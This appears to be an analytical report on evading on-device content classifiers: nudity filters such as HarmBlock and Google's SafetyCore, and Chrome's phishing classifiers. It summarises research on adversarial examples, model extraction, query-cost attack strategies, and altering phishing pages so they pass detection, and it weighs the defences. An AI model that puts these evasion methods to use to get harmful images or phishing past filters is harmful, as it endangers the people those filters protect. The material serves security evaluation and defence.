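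In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote that there was still no consensus on what mechanism causes adversarial examples, and proposed another explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly disturbs the others. Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the disturbance stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features until their combined effect outweighs the feature that matters. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally made the network easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. The evidence from a real image network is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly.

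*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that more inputs make adversarial examples easier to produce, including ones that aim for a particular wrong answer. Salvatore and colleagues measured the variety of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a single class. For a standard network with 150,528 inputs, these pictures varied in more than 130,000 independent directions, while natural pictures of one class varied in about 20. If a network can classify almost any kind of noise as a cat, then every picture of a dog is very close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

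The method started each search from random noise, which may account for part of that huge number. However, across 18 networks, those with smaller spaces of this kind also had higher robust accuracy, so the measure does seem relevant to attacks.

Whichever account is right, training for average performance leaves the weakness in place, so higher accuracy on ordinary pictures is no reason to expect fewer adversarial examples. Training against worst-case pictures does help, though it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones somewhat.

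### Fifty tries

An attacker can also defeat a filter without any mathematics, by trying repeatedly. Suppose a filter catches 95% of altered nude pictures, and someone makes 50 altered copies of one picture, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that the filter catches all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one passes. Fourteen copies are enough for better than even odds. The attacker can test the copies on their own phone and send only one that passes.

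The tries are rarely independent in practice, because all the versions show the same thing. At one extreme, 5% of pictures pass in every version and the rest in none, so the attacker's chance stays at 5% even with 50 versions. Or suppose that half of all pictures never pass, while each version of the others has an independent 10% chance. With 50 versions, the attacker then succeeds for about half of all pictures. A test that tries each picture once would show an average pass rate of 5% in both cases. To tell them apart, the tester has to try many versions of each picture and report how many pictures got through at least once.

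Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. If the attacker learns from each answer, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so the overall chance of success could exceed 92%.

### When almost every picture is harmless

False positives add a difficulty that has nothing to do with clever attackers. Take a filter with 95% recall that also flags 5% of harmless pictures, and run it on 10,000 pictures with different numbers of nude ones among them:

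| Nude pictures in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 20 | 19 | 499 | 4% |

The filter's accuracy is 95% in every row, but its precision falls sharply as nude pictures become rarer. Precision is *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)), where *π* is the share of nude pictures, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. In the last row, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, because 9,980 of the 10,000 pictures are harmless.

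The last row is probably closer to an ordinary phone than the first. The phone's owner would see about 26 false alarms for every correct one, and would soon dismiss the warnings or look for a way to turn them off. The vendor can also lower the threshold only so far in response to evasion, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms.

### What HarmBlock's 95% covers

The UK government cited HarmBlock, a product from the British company SafeToNet, as proof that phones can block nudity. HarmBlock is built into the HMD Fuse, a children's phone that the Finnish company HMD launched in Britain in August 2025. HMD was still the only manufacturer shipping phones with HarmBlock in October 2026, according to LBC's *'Parents can sleep more easily now'*.

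According to HMD's *How does the HarmBlock AI function?*, HarmBlock stops the camera from capturing nudity, blocks the screen when nudity appears on it, blocks websites, and deletes stored files in which it detects nudity. Website blocking starts with a list of forbidden sites, so part of the protection doesn't depend on image classification.

HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* reports a "weighted average accuracy of up to 95%" at identifying explicit and neutral content, and warns that performance may vary in real life. SafeToNet, which makes the software, ran the test. HMD doesn't give the number of pictures, the weights behind the average, or separate rates for false positives and false negatives. "Up to" suggests that 95% was the best of several results. A parent can't work out from such a figure how often the phone will block a harmless picture, as the table of false alarms shows.

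SafeToNet's *How HarmBlock Works*, from July 2026, is much more informative. On a benchmark the company assembled itself, the current model was 97.78% accurate, detected 92.78% of explicit pictures and flagged 0.54% of harmless ones. The three figures are consistent only if about a quarter of the benchmark pictures were explicit, in which case about 98% of the flags would be correct. If 20 of 10,000 pictures were explicit, the same rates would give about 19 correct flags and 54 false alarms, so only about 26% of the flags would be correct.

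On the benchmark, the model also missed about one explicit picture in 14, although SafeToNet doesn't describe these pictures as altered to defeat it. SafeToNet's *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* acknowledges that the model can miss explicit pictures and flag harmless ones, and says the company prefers to err on the side of caution, for example with swimwear or underwear. A Pickr journalist reports in *HMD's new device is the first phone I've struggled to be impartial* that some "very soft" images set off the block in an HMD demonstration. In early tests, pigs and hairless animals sometimes activated visual features that the model associates with explicit content. But on the benchmark, the model missed explicit pictures at 13 times the rate at which it flagged harmless ones, which is odd for a cautious filter. The phone may use a lower threshold than the benchmark did.

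Even a low false-positive rate produces frequent false alarms when a filter checks the screen every few seconds. TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reported at launch that HarmBlock took a snapshot of the screen every six to seven seconds, or roughly 550 an hour. If it wrongly flagged 0.54% of them, it would interrupt harmless use about three times an hour. SafeToNet reduces false alarms by checking that several frames agree before it acts and by skipping frames that have hardly changed, but it hasn't published the resulting false-alarm rate.

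HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?* states that the user cannot uninstall HarmBlock or bypass it with VPNs "or similar software", and that only the parent's app can switch it off. The claim about VPNs is believable, because a VPN reroutes internet traffic without changing what appears on the screen, which is what HarmBlock checks. But HMD's statement only covers removing the filter or hiding the source of a picture. It doesn't support the broader claim that nobody can get around HarmBlock, because it doesn't cover a picture altered to lower its score, or a child who picks up another device, which Pickr considered the easy way round.

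TechRadar quoted SafeToNet's founder, Richard Pursey, as saying that HarmBlock "can't be removed, tricked, or worked around" and has "zero loopholes". "Tricked" would cover evasion, and that claim is inconsistent with a filter missing one explicit picture in 14 on its maker's own benchmark. The corresponding quotation in HMD's launch press release (2025) contains neither phrase.

No outside test published so far seems to have measured evasion. The Independent's *I've found the perfect first phone for kids* repeats the claim that even a tech-savvy child can't bypass the filter, but its reviewer, who used the phone for almost three weeks, reported no attempt to fool the filter with altered pictures. TechRadar found the filter "remarkably effective" in a demonstration at the launch event.

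The Internet Watch Foundation's evaluation carries more weight because it tested the model on real abuse images under controlled conditions, which SafeToNet's engineers could not lawfully have done themselves. SafeToNet says that at the most protective setting, the model classed the whole sample as harmful, with no observed increase in false positives on neutral pictures. But it doesn't give the sample size. If the sample were 100 pictures, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3% even with no misses. SafeToNet also doesn't describe any attempt by the foundation to alter pictures so that they would pass the filter.

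SafeToNet says it did its own adversarial testing to check whether cropping, recolouring, overlays and similar changes weakened detection. It hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers tried each change once or searched for the worst combination. In its *Other Frequently Asked Questions*, the company says that HarmBlock can be independently evaluated and that assessors should consider whether any such product is "non-circumventable", but it names no completed assessment of this kind. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it asks outside researchers to report any way of "evading, degrading or switching off" the protection, and says it will not unreasonably try to stop them from publishing what they find.

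## What changes when every user holds a copy of the model?

SafeToNet asks anyone who finds a way around HarmBlock to tell the company. People who look for one on their own phones don't have to, and the company may never learn that they tried. When a filter runs on a server, every test picture has to pass through the operator's computers, so the operator can log the pictures, limit how many an account submits and ban accounts that submit too many bad ones. A vendor that puts the filter on the phone gives up these controls. It also hands over the model file, though it can try to hide it.

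### What a flagged picture costs

Researchers used to rate black-box attacks by the total number of queries they needed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is the wrong measure for a security gate, because a query that the filter flags costs the attacker far more than one it passes. In a simplified notation, their formula is

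cost = *Nc* + *Fp*

where *N* is the total number of queries, *c* the small cost of any query, *F* the number that the filter flags, and *p* the penalty for each of those. They estimated from the published policies of Facebook and Twitter that the penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the basic cost. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

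When researchers ran several existing attacks against a standard image classifier, it flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. Much of this comes from how the attacks search. For example, an attacker might have a row of 10,000 pictures that changes gradually from one the filter flags to one it passes, with a single switching point. Checking the middle picture, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and so on, finds the switch in about 13 queries, and the filter flags about half of them. Starting at the passing end and moving along one picture at a time takes 5,000 queries on average, but the filter flags only the last.

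If the penalty is 1,000 times the basic cost, the quick search costs about 6,700 units and the slow one about 6,000. The slow search saves little, and with a smaller penalty it saves nothing. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) found a better compromise by dividing the row unevenly, in proportion to the two costs. Together with a similar change to another part of the attack, this lowered the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

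They also pointed out that even queries that pass the filter count toward the daily posting limit, which is 2,400 on X, formerly Twitter. If X suspends an account after ten violations, an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million passing ones would use up about 10 accounts through violations, but about 400 through the daily limit if the attacker opened a new account each time instead of waiting. An attacker who ignored the penalties would use up accounts even faster. If the filter flagged half of the posts, each account would last for about 20 posts.

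Debenedetti and colleagues also used 200 pictures to attack a commercial nudity detector that runs on a server. To avoid collecting explicit material, they took the pictures from a standard research dataset, choosing ones that another classifier had confidently labelled as explicit. They compared an existing attack with a version they had redesigned to trigger fewer flags. The table gives the number of queries each attack needed for a typical picture, and the number of accounts this would use up at seven violations per account. The last column assumes that the same detector ran on the attacker's phone and took 10 milliseconds per check.

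| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Accounts used up on a server | Time on the attacker's phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 225 | 172 | about 25 | 2.3 seconds |
| Redesigned | 311 | 79 | about 12 | 3.1 seconds |

The account figures are estimates because the attack targeted a detector sold as a developer service, which charged the same for every query and where explicit pictures were expected. The alterations were also noticeable, changing colour values by up to 32 out of 255, although the pictures still showed the same thing.

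### Probing at home

On the attacker's own phone nobody imposes a penalty, so *p* is zero and only the total number of queries matters. The existing attack beats the redesigned one here because it needs 225 queries instead of 311. In the row of pictures, the quick search needs 13 queries and the slow one 5,000. Moving a filter from a server to the phone therefore makes each query easier to make and also lets the attacker go back to fast, clumsy methods that would incur penalties on a server.

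Offline probing also gives the defender no warning. A server's operator can spot the attacker's test pictures and add them to the training data before the attack succeeds, but the vendor of an on-device filter may hear of a successful attack only when recipients complain. The vendor can't easily fix this by collecting flagged pictures, because the filter runs on the phone to protect users' privacy, and Apple and Google have promised not to collect them.

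A hostile sender can test pictures on their own copy of the model, so the recipient's phone receives only the one that passes. The sender can then send that picture to thousands of other people whose phones run the same version of the model. If the model ran on a server, its operator could respond by changing it for everybody at once, but phones install updates at different times, and some never do.

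### The SafetyCore test

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) recovered the nudity classifier behind the warnings in Google Messages from a phone, where Google had stored it without encryption. They built a copy on which they could calculate adversarial examples. They noticed no significant difference between the quantised model and their reconstruction, so quantisation didn't protect it. They altered three harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and warned that they might contain nudity.

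This is good evidence that an induced false alarm can work against a filter in everyday use, even after the picture has been sent through a real messaging app. It doesn't establish a success rate, because the researchers don't say how many pictures they tried. Even if they tried only these three, an attack that works on 37% of pictures would succeed on all three about one time in 20.

The evidence for evasion is weaker. Guyomard and colleagues state that the same method makes the filter pass an explicit picture, but they show no example for ethical reasons. The claim is plausible because the calculation is the same with the goal reversed. Evasion may be harder or easier than causing a false alarm, depending on how far typical explicit and harmless pictures score from the threshold.

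They go further and conclude that attackers could fully bypass the filter whatever the picture shows, since all Android devices share the model. Their test doesn't support so broad a claim, because they used only one phone, a Pixel 6 with Android 15, and one version of SafetyCore. The pictures also reached the classifier without lossy compression, which they acknowledge would have removed part of the alteration.

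All three researchers work at Skyld AI, a French company whose business is protecting models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unprotected ones are vulnerable. That is no reason to doubt that Google Messages blurred the pictures, but an independent replication would be valuable, and none seems to exist for a later version. The paper mentions no report to Google, and Google does not appear to have responded publicly.

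One attempt to use the model to reconstruct what its training pictures looked like quickly failed, perhaps because the pictures in each category were too varied. Someone with a copy of the model can therefore use it to find its mistakes, but may not be able to recover its training data.

In Google Messages, the recipient can dismiss a false alarm with a tap or two. Errors will matter more if Google connects SafetyCore to the Photo Picker, as the code Siddiqui described suggests, because a picture altered to fool the shared model in one app may well fool it in others.

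### How exposed are the models in other apps?

Like Google, many developers leave their models unencrypted. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores. They found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored them without encryption. They then tried deliberately simple extraction methods on apps that did encrypt their models, and succeeded with 66% of them. Eighteen of the extracted models served 347 apps, since many developers buy ready-made models from the same few suppliers.

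Sun and colleagues said in a conference talk that they contacted 12 major vendors and received five replies. Two vendors had not known about the leaks or their impact, and two others understood the impact but had no good solution.

A larger survey suggests that exposure remained common. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, studied about 210,000 Android apps. They recovered 16,500 models, according to Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 71 research papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. Taking models out of the app's installation package worked for 49% of all models and 34% of distinct ones. More advanced methods, which read a model from memory or infer it from physical traces such as timing, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. The typical exposed model is therefore one its developer left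 unprotected, and developers who make some effort to protect their models do gain some protection.

Many people came to regard iPhone models as safer because Apple's standard model format withholds the trained weights from outsiders. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,907 apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. That share overstates how common the models were, because the researchers picked some of the apps expecting them to contain one. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps, 190 had models, or about 8%. The researchers attacked ten models in Apple's format and fooled all ten, with an average success rate of 75%. Huang, Zheng and colleagues explain in their survey that the attacks worked without the weights by using the Android versions of the apps as stand-ins. A developer who hides a model on one platform can therefore expose much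 of it on another.

Public models expose apps to attack in a similar way. Most app developers build on a published model, keeping many of its layers and retraining the rest on their own pictures, a practice called transfer learning. An attacker who identifies the published model can calculate adversarial examples on it and try them on the app. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, did this to ten Android apps and fooled every one at least some of the time, but only 23% of the altered pictures worked.

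Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, got better results by retraining the published original to resemble the app's model before calculating the alterations. This attack succeeded against 38 of 53 apps, or 72%. Among 63,112 apps, they had found 394 that contained models in the most common Android format. They excluded 280 that used only a standard Google package for faces, barcodes and text. Of the remaining 114, 53 contained a model adapted from a public original that they could identify. The 72% therefore applies to apps that suited the attack, and the same 38 apps are about 10% of the 394.

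The researchers attributed the 15 failures to missing files listing the models' categories and a shortage of pictures for rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer, so the failures don't show that those models were robust. The 38 successes include any app that some altered pictures could fool, even if others did not. For each of the three apps they describe in detail, Huang and Chen altered 50 pictures. They fooled a skin cancer detector with 47, a traffic sign reader with 38 and a banknote reader with 28.

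The results are weak evidence of how often a nudity filter would fail, because none of these three was a content filter and their users want correct answers. But they do suggest that the vendor of such a filter can't rely on encryption alone if its model is closely related to a network that anyone can download.

### Can the vendor hide the model?

Encryption keeps people from reading the model file, but the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. Someone with full control of the phone can then look for the decrypted copy in memory, which is how Sun and colleagues got past it. Engineers have therefore tried to protect the model while it is running. Huang, Zheng and colleagues collected measurements of the benefits and costs:

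| Protection | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Recovery of the weights fell from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| Binding the model to its app | Copied models lose their usefulness and altered ones do not start | 449 milliseconds of extra start-up time on average; automatic protection worked for 37 of 43 apps |
| Whole model in trusted hardware | Weights and intermediate results stay isolated | 5.2–28.3% longer wait for a language model's first output |
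| Sensitive parts in trusted hardware | Nearly as much protection as isolating everything, at up to 25 times the speed of earlier designs | 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the hardware beforehand |
| Disguised calculations outside trusted hardware | 6.5 times better defence | 46% overhead |

Each row comes from a different experiment, so the figures can't rank the methods.

Obfuscation scrambles a model without changing what it computes. An early version renamed the model's parts, rearranged its structure and inserted unnecessary layers. It slowed the model by only about 1%, but used about 20% more memory and added 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app. Its developers later found that someone could get past the obfuscation by observing the model as it ran. Their next version, the one in the table, couples the network's operations so that they produce correct values only when run together.

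Obfuscation makes it harder to calculate pictures that fool the model, since recovering half the weights is much less useful to an attacker than recovering nearly all of them. But the obfuscated model has to give the same verdicts as the original to filter equally well, so any picture that fools the original also fools the obfuscated version.

Hua and colleagues bind a model to its app by modifying the model to need a secret key, which the genuine app derives from its own digital signature. Without the key, a copied model gives poor results. When the app starts, it also checks the model and stops running if somebody has changed it. For a filter, this check may be more valuable than the key, because it obstructs a device holder who wants to swap in a model that passes everything. However, the check runs on the device holder's phone, so a skilled person may be able to alter or remove it. Binding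 also does nothing against an attacker who leaves the app intact and feeds it pictures.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose contents the rest of the device cannot read. It protects the model best, since even someone who controls the operating system should not be able to read the model there. But it has little memory and limited access to the chips that run neural networks quickly. Some designs put the whole model inside, and others only the most revealing parts. One design keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, and without them the model's accuracy drops to 10%.

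Another approach disguises the heavy calculations, runs them on the phone's faster, unprotected chips, and removes the disguise inside the trusted hardware. Wang and colleagues broke one such scheme by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model that the private model was built from. They then designed the stronger version in the table, which spends about 41% of its running time recovering the true results.

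Some of these drawbacks may be smaller for an image filter. The 5.2–28.3% delay, for example, was measured on a language model, which is typically far larger than the five-megabyte network described earlier. The bigger obstacle is probably the variety of phones, chips and model formats. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that no widely adopted system lets developers put their models in trusted hardware without extra work. This should be easier for Apple and Google, which control their operating systems, than for independent app developers.

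Most of this research is about competitors stealing expensive models rather than adversaries evading filters. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of attack papers dealt with adversarial inputs, but no defence papers did. Half of the defences were meant to protect intellectual property. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list obfuscation as a defence against adversarial examples, but it helps only by hindering the attacker's calculation of them.

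### A hidden model still answers

Even if a vendor hides the model's weights perfectly, the phone must still act on the model's classification, and its owner can see whether it blurred the picture. An attacker needs only that information for the kind of search that Debenedetti and colleagues studied. They point out that such attacks also apply to hardware-protected models when the attacker has the device, and give a phone's authentication mechanism as an example.

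An attacker can also automate the work instead of judging each blur by eye. Ren and colleagues automatically reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps by using each app's own code to run its model, according to a summary by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. Encryption and obfuscation were not enough to prevent this.

Android's new classification interface may soon make queries even easier, because an attacker can write an app that uses it. The documentation marked the interface as under development in August 2026, according to ilsoftware.it, so Google could still restrict who can call it or how often.

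Limiting queries is harder for a filter than for a lock screen, where phones already limit wrong passcode guesses, because a filter has to make far more checks. HarmBlock checked the screen about 550 times an hour at launch, so the 225 queries used in the attack on the commercial detector would equal about 25 minutes of normal operation. Counting only flagged pictures would better separate attackers from ordinary users, since few people receive 172 nude pictures in an afternoon.

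If the phone stopped filtering when the count reached the limit, an attacker could switch the filter off by triggering it repeatedly. If it blocked every picture instead, a harasser could disable someone's messaging app by sending them enough nude pictures. Slowing the checks would be safer, but an attacker with several cheap phones could divide the queries among them.

### What secrecy does buy

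Keeping the model secret still makes attacks harder, sometimes much harder. Zhou and colleagues took 244 models from real apps and converted 92.6% of them into a form that lets an attacker directly calculate changes to an input. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, attacks with this access succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. On those figures, a vendor who could keep the model secret would stop about nine-tenths of the attacks that now succeed.

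That is probably too optimistic, because the result depends on which black-box attack the researchers choose for comparison. In another experiment covered by the same review, attackers collected an app's answers, trained a substitute model to imitate them, and used the substitute to work out how to alter the images. The attack succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten real apps. The two experiments used different apps, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but keeping the model secret seems to protect better against impatient attackers than against those willing to build a substitute.

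A secret model may also force attackers to make more visible changes. In Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments, the redesigned attack got the typical change down to 8 steps per colour value against models running on the researchers' own computers, but only to 32 against the commercial detector, though with fewer flagged queries. They attribute the difference mainly to the detector accepting only ordinary image files, which can't record changes smaller than one step, so secrecy may explain little of it. Any bigger changes that secrecy does force would hinder phishers more than people who send unsolicited nude pictures.

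Delaying extraction also helps defenders. If extracting a model takes weeks and the vendor replaces it every month, attackers who rely on the extracted copy have little time to use it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that developers' customised encryption and software can make extraction a substantial job.

However, secrecy also keeps out independent testers. Guyomard and colleagues could examine SafetyCore's model so easily because Google had left it unencrypted. If Google had hidden it well, the public would know less about how the filter fails, but anyone with an Android phone and enough patience could still have searched for pictures it misclassifies.

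## What happened when researchers tested Chrome's phishing classifier?

Outside researchers have been testing Chrome's phishing filter since at least 2016, far longer than SafetyCore has existed. They can do this because Google publishes most of the browser's code as an open-source project called Chromium. Chrome now has two on-device classifiers for phishing. The older one uses a page's address, code and text, and the newer one uses a screenshot. Researchers who tried to get pages past them have succeeded every time, but several misunderstood what Chrome does with the classifiers' results.

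### The classifier that reads code

The older classifier adds up weighted evidence, much as early spam filters did. Liang, Su and colleagues extracted its 2,130 scoring rules from Chromium in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). Each rule had a weight, and nearly all had one to four conditions, such as whether the page contained a password field or a particular phrase. Chrome essentially added the weights of the rules that a page matched and converted the total, *z*, to a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

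Google had tried to keep the conditions secret by storing them as hashes, fixed-length codes that nobody can convert back into the original text. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches a stored hash. Liang and colleagues did this with large collections of words and web addresses. They recovered every condition of 1,807 rules (84.8%), some conditions of another 196, and none of the conditions of the remaining 127.

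They then altered 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that collects reports of phishing. One method added features typical of harmless pages, and the other removed suspicious ones. With either method, all 100 pages passed the filter in Chrome 45, the latest version at the time. A copy of Chase bank's login page originally scored 0.9986 (a *z* of about 6.6). Adding six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784 (a *z* of about −1.0), an average drop in *z* of about 1.25 per phrase.

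Google's engineers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page in this way and keep it both usable and convincing. The argument is weak because the filter read the page's code, much of which visitors never see.

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested what attackers could do with less knowledge. They ran 3,000 phishing sites through the same classifier, which flagged only 305. They then altered these 305 under three conditions. The attacker knew the rules and their weights in the first, and only the rules in the second. In the third, the attacker knew neither but could still see each page's score. All 305 sites got past the classifier under every condition. The attacks took less than a second per site on average and left screenshots of the pages unchanged. Hiding the rules would therefore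 have achieved little as long as attackers could still obtain the score.

Some of the altered sites also fooled TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security company Bitdefender whose workings the researchers didn't know. TrafficLight had caught 32 of the 305 original sites. When the researchers altered those 32 without any knowledge of Chrome's rules, 26 (81.25%) got past it. When they used the rules but not the weights, 16 did, and when they used full knowledge of the classifier, none did. Lei and colleagues explain that a fully informed attacker makes a few changes that matter only to Chrome, while an attacker without that knowledge changes much more and so happens to remove what other filters look for. The 81.25% is the highest of three results on a small sample, but it suggests that a phisher can prepare pages against one filter and use them against another.

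As a defence, Lei and colleagues proposed comparing each new page's structure with pages that the filter had recently caught. Their method, Pelican, recognised all 915 altered versions. However, it works only if the filter has already caught the original, and a phisher who tests pages at home never has to put the original online. They also found groups of rules that made evasion especially easy. Switching off one group raised the average number of changes needed for the highest-scoring pages from about 1,330 to 3,015, with no new errors on 15,000 legitimate sites. But the attack program made about 1,000 such changes in 0.3 seconds, so the extra changes would delay an attacker by perhaps half a second.

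### The classifier that looks at the page

Liang and colleagues had recommended replacing the rules with a deep neural network, arguing that nobody could work out what its internal features mean. By 2022, Chrome had added a neural network that classifies screenshots, so an attacker trying to evade it would have to change what people see. But attackers don't need to understand a network's features if they can calculate which pixel changes lower its score.

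In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues did that calculation in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. The model they extracted is only 3.05 megabytes. Chrome shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to the model. The model returns one score for harmless pages and 18 for different kinds of phishing page, each with its own threshold. Google conceals the names of the 18 phishing categories, but Miao and colleagues inferred from the scores that the categories probably represent often-imitated companies such as Microsoft and Netflix.

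The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier caught, 50 from PhishTank and 85 from a similar service called OpenPhish. After they altered the pages, all 135 got past the classifier. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average without a graphics chip. Twenty of the pages would also have set off the older classifier, but the method from 2016 still got them past it.

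These alterations survived Chrome's shrinking of the screenshot, even though one pixel of the small image represents about 900 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 screen. The researchers knew how Chrome does the shrinking, so they designed the alteration for the small image first and then found changes to the full-size page that would produce it. A victim's browser window may have different dimensions, which would change how the page shrinks, and Miao and colleagues don't report results for other window sizes.

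To find out whether people would notice the alterations, the researchers showed 23 computer science students original and altered pages for five seconds each and asked them to mark anything that seemed out of place. The students missed most of the alterations. They found the alteration in 34.0% of their answers about altered pages, and reported one that didn't exist in 33.1% of their answers about originals. The comparison is slightly unfair to the students, because an answer about an altered page counted only if they marked the right place.

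Phishers may not need such subtlety. The text/plain blog post *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* gives two examples of real phishing pages that obtained people's passwords without looking much like the genuine login page. Eric Lawrence, who writes the blog, has worked on browsers at both Google and Microsoft.

Miao and colleagues tried two defences. The first was adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered pages to the training data with their correct labels. After a short retraining on 50 of the 135 altered pages, the classifier caught all of the other 85. The second was smoothing the screenshot before classification to remove faint alterations. With smoothing, the classifier caught 92 of the 135, or 68.1%.

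Those are good results for so little work, but the test was easy. The researchers had made all 135 alterations against the original classifier, whereas a phisher would download the improved Chrome and calculate new ones. The paper also doesn't report how many legitimate pages the retrained classifier flagged, which matters because a classifier that flagged every page would also catch 85 out of 85. Miao and colleagues expected attackers to find ways around any fixed defence and recommended retraining the classifier regularly.

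### How much phishing does Chrome catch when nobody tampers with it?

The attack studies of 2020 and 2023 began with pages that the classifier caught, so they don't measure how often attackers need to alter a page. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) followed Chrome's filter for three years and reported a detection rate of 14%. That rate covers only the older classifier, which reads a page's code, and not Chrome's phishing protection as a whole. The researchers did not measure false positives.

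In May 2020, the researchers visited 300 phishing pages from PhishTank. Chrome did not classify 34% of them and flagged 14% of the rest, or about 9% of all 300. Later, they tested successive versions of the classifier on 100 new pages each, and the last version flagged 14%, compared with 2% for an earlier one. Rates vary a good deal between samples of this size, and a separate set of 100 pages from May 2020 gave a rate of only 4%. But the general level seems right, because the same classifier flagged about 10% of the phishing sites in Lei and colleagues' study and would have flagged 15% of Miao and colleagues' pages.

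Chrome never classified some pages, either because the model failed to load or because extracting their features took longer than the half-second limit. An attacker who can make the check fail doesn't need to fool the classifier. Android's "unclassified" verdict poses the same problem for app developers.

Pourmohamad and colleagues also tested whether a detection on one person's computer protects anyone else. They put harmless imitations of phishing sites online, visited them with Chrome without reporting them, and watched for seven days to see whether Google added them to its blocklist, which several browsers use. In May 2020, only 1 of 175 such sites appeared on it. The researchers told Google about their findings in 2021, and by April 2023 the results had improved:

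| Type of site | Chrome's protection setting | Blocklisted within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login page, address resembling a brand | Standard | 16 of 35 |
| Login page, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, random address | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, address resembling a brand | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form at first | Standard | 0 of 35 |
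| No login form at first | Enhanced | 0 of 35 |

Detection was slow even where it worked. Google blocklisted no sites within the first 30 minutes and only about 10% of the uncloaked login pages within the first hour.

The most surprising result is that Google blocklisted only 4 of the 70 cloaked sites, which show a harmless page to security companies' automated visitors and the phishing page to everybody else. Lawrence considers cloaking one of the best reasons to detect phishing in the browser, because the attacker has to show the victim the phishing page. The most likely explanation for the low number is that Google's servers visited each suspicious address themselves before deciding whether to blocklist it, and the site showed them the harmless page. This is a guess, because Pourmohamad and colleagues could not observe what happened on Google's servers.

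### An engineer's correction

Daniel Rubery, a Chrome engineer, wrote in September 2025 that a high visual score is not enough for Chrome to flag a page. He was answering Hoang Nguyen Dai's question on Chromium's developer mailing list, *How visual model in client-side detection works?* (2025). Two papers describe the system differently. Pourmohamad and colleagues wrote that Chrome displays a warning as soon as either classifier's score passes its threshold, and a diagram in Miao and colleagues' paper shows the image classifier blocking pages by itself.

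Rubery explained that Chrome divides the work between the device and Google's servers. If a visual score passes its threshold, Chrome sends data about the page to Safe Browsing, Google's central service against dangerous sites, for a more demanding analysis. The user gets a warning only if Safe Browsing concludes that the page is phishing. The code-reading classifier can't produce a warning by itself either. Google designs both on-device models to use few computing resources and have high recall, and relies on the server to give the warnings high precision.

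The published descriptions of the classifier as blocking pages are therefore wrong, at least for Chrome as it worked in 2025. Earlier versions may have behaved differently, though Miao and colleagues themselves wrote that Chrome reported pages flagged by the older classifier to Google for confirmation. The 14% is the share of phishing pages that one of the two on-device models would have passed on for a closer look, not the share for which Chrome shows a warning.

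The correction makes the biggest difference for induced false alarms. Someone who designs a harmless page to trigger the on-device classifier must also get the server to flag it before anyone sees a warning, and none of the four studies tried to do that. Lawrence points out that an attacker could also send the server faked browser reports to try to get an innocent site blocked. The server therefore can't accept browser reports without checking them.

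Rubery's explanation doesn't undermine Miao and colleagues' finding that all 135 altered pages got past the image classifier. If a page scores below the thresholds of both classifiers, nothing prompts Chrome to send it to the server for analysis, so the quality of the server's check makes no difference.

Google might still have caught those pages on the open web, where a user could report a page, or Google could find its address in an email and visit it. The experiment could not include an inspection by Google's servers because the researchers kept the pages on a local web server, and they had to modify Chromium to classify pages there.

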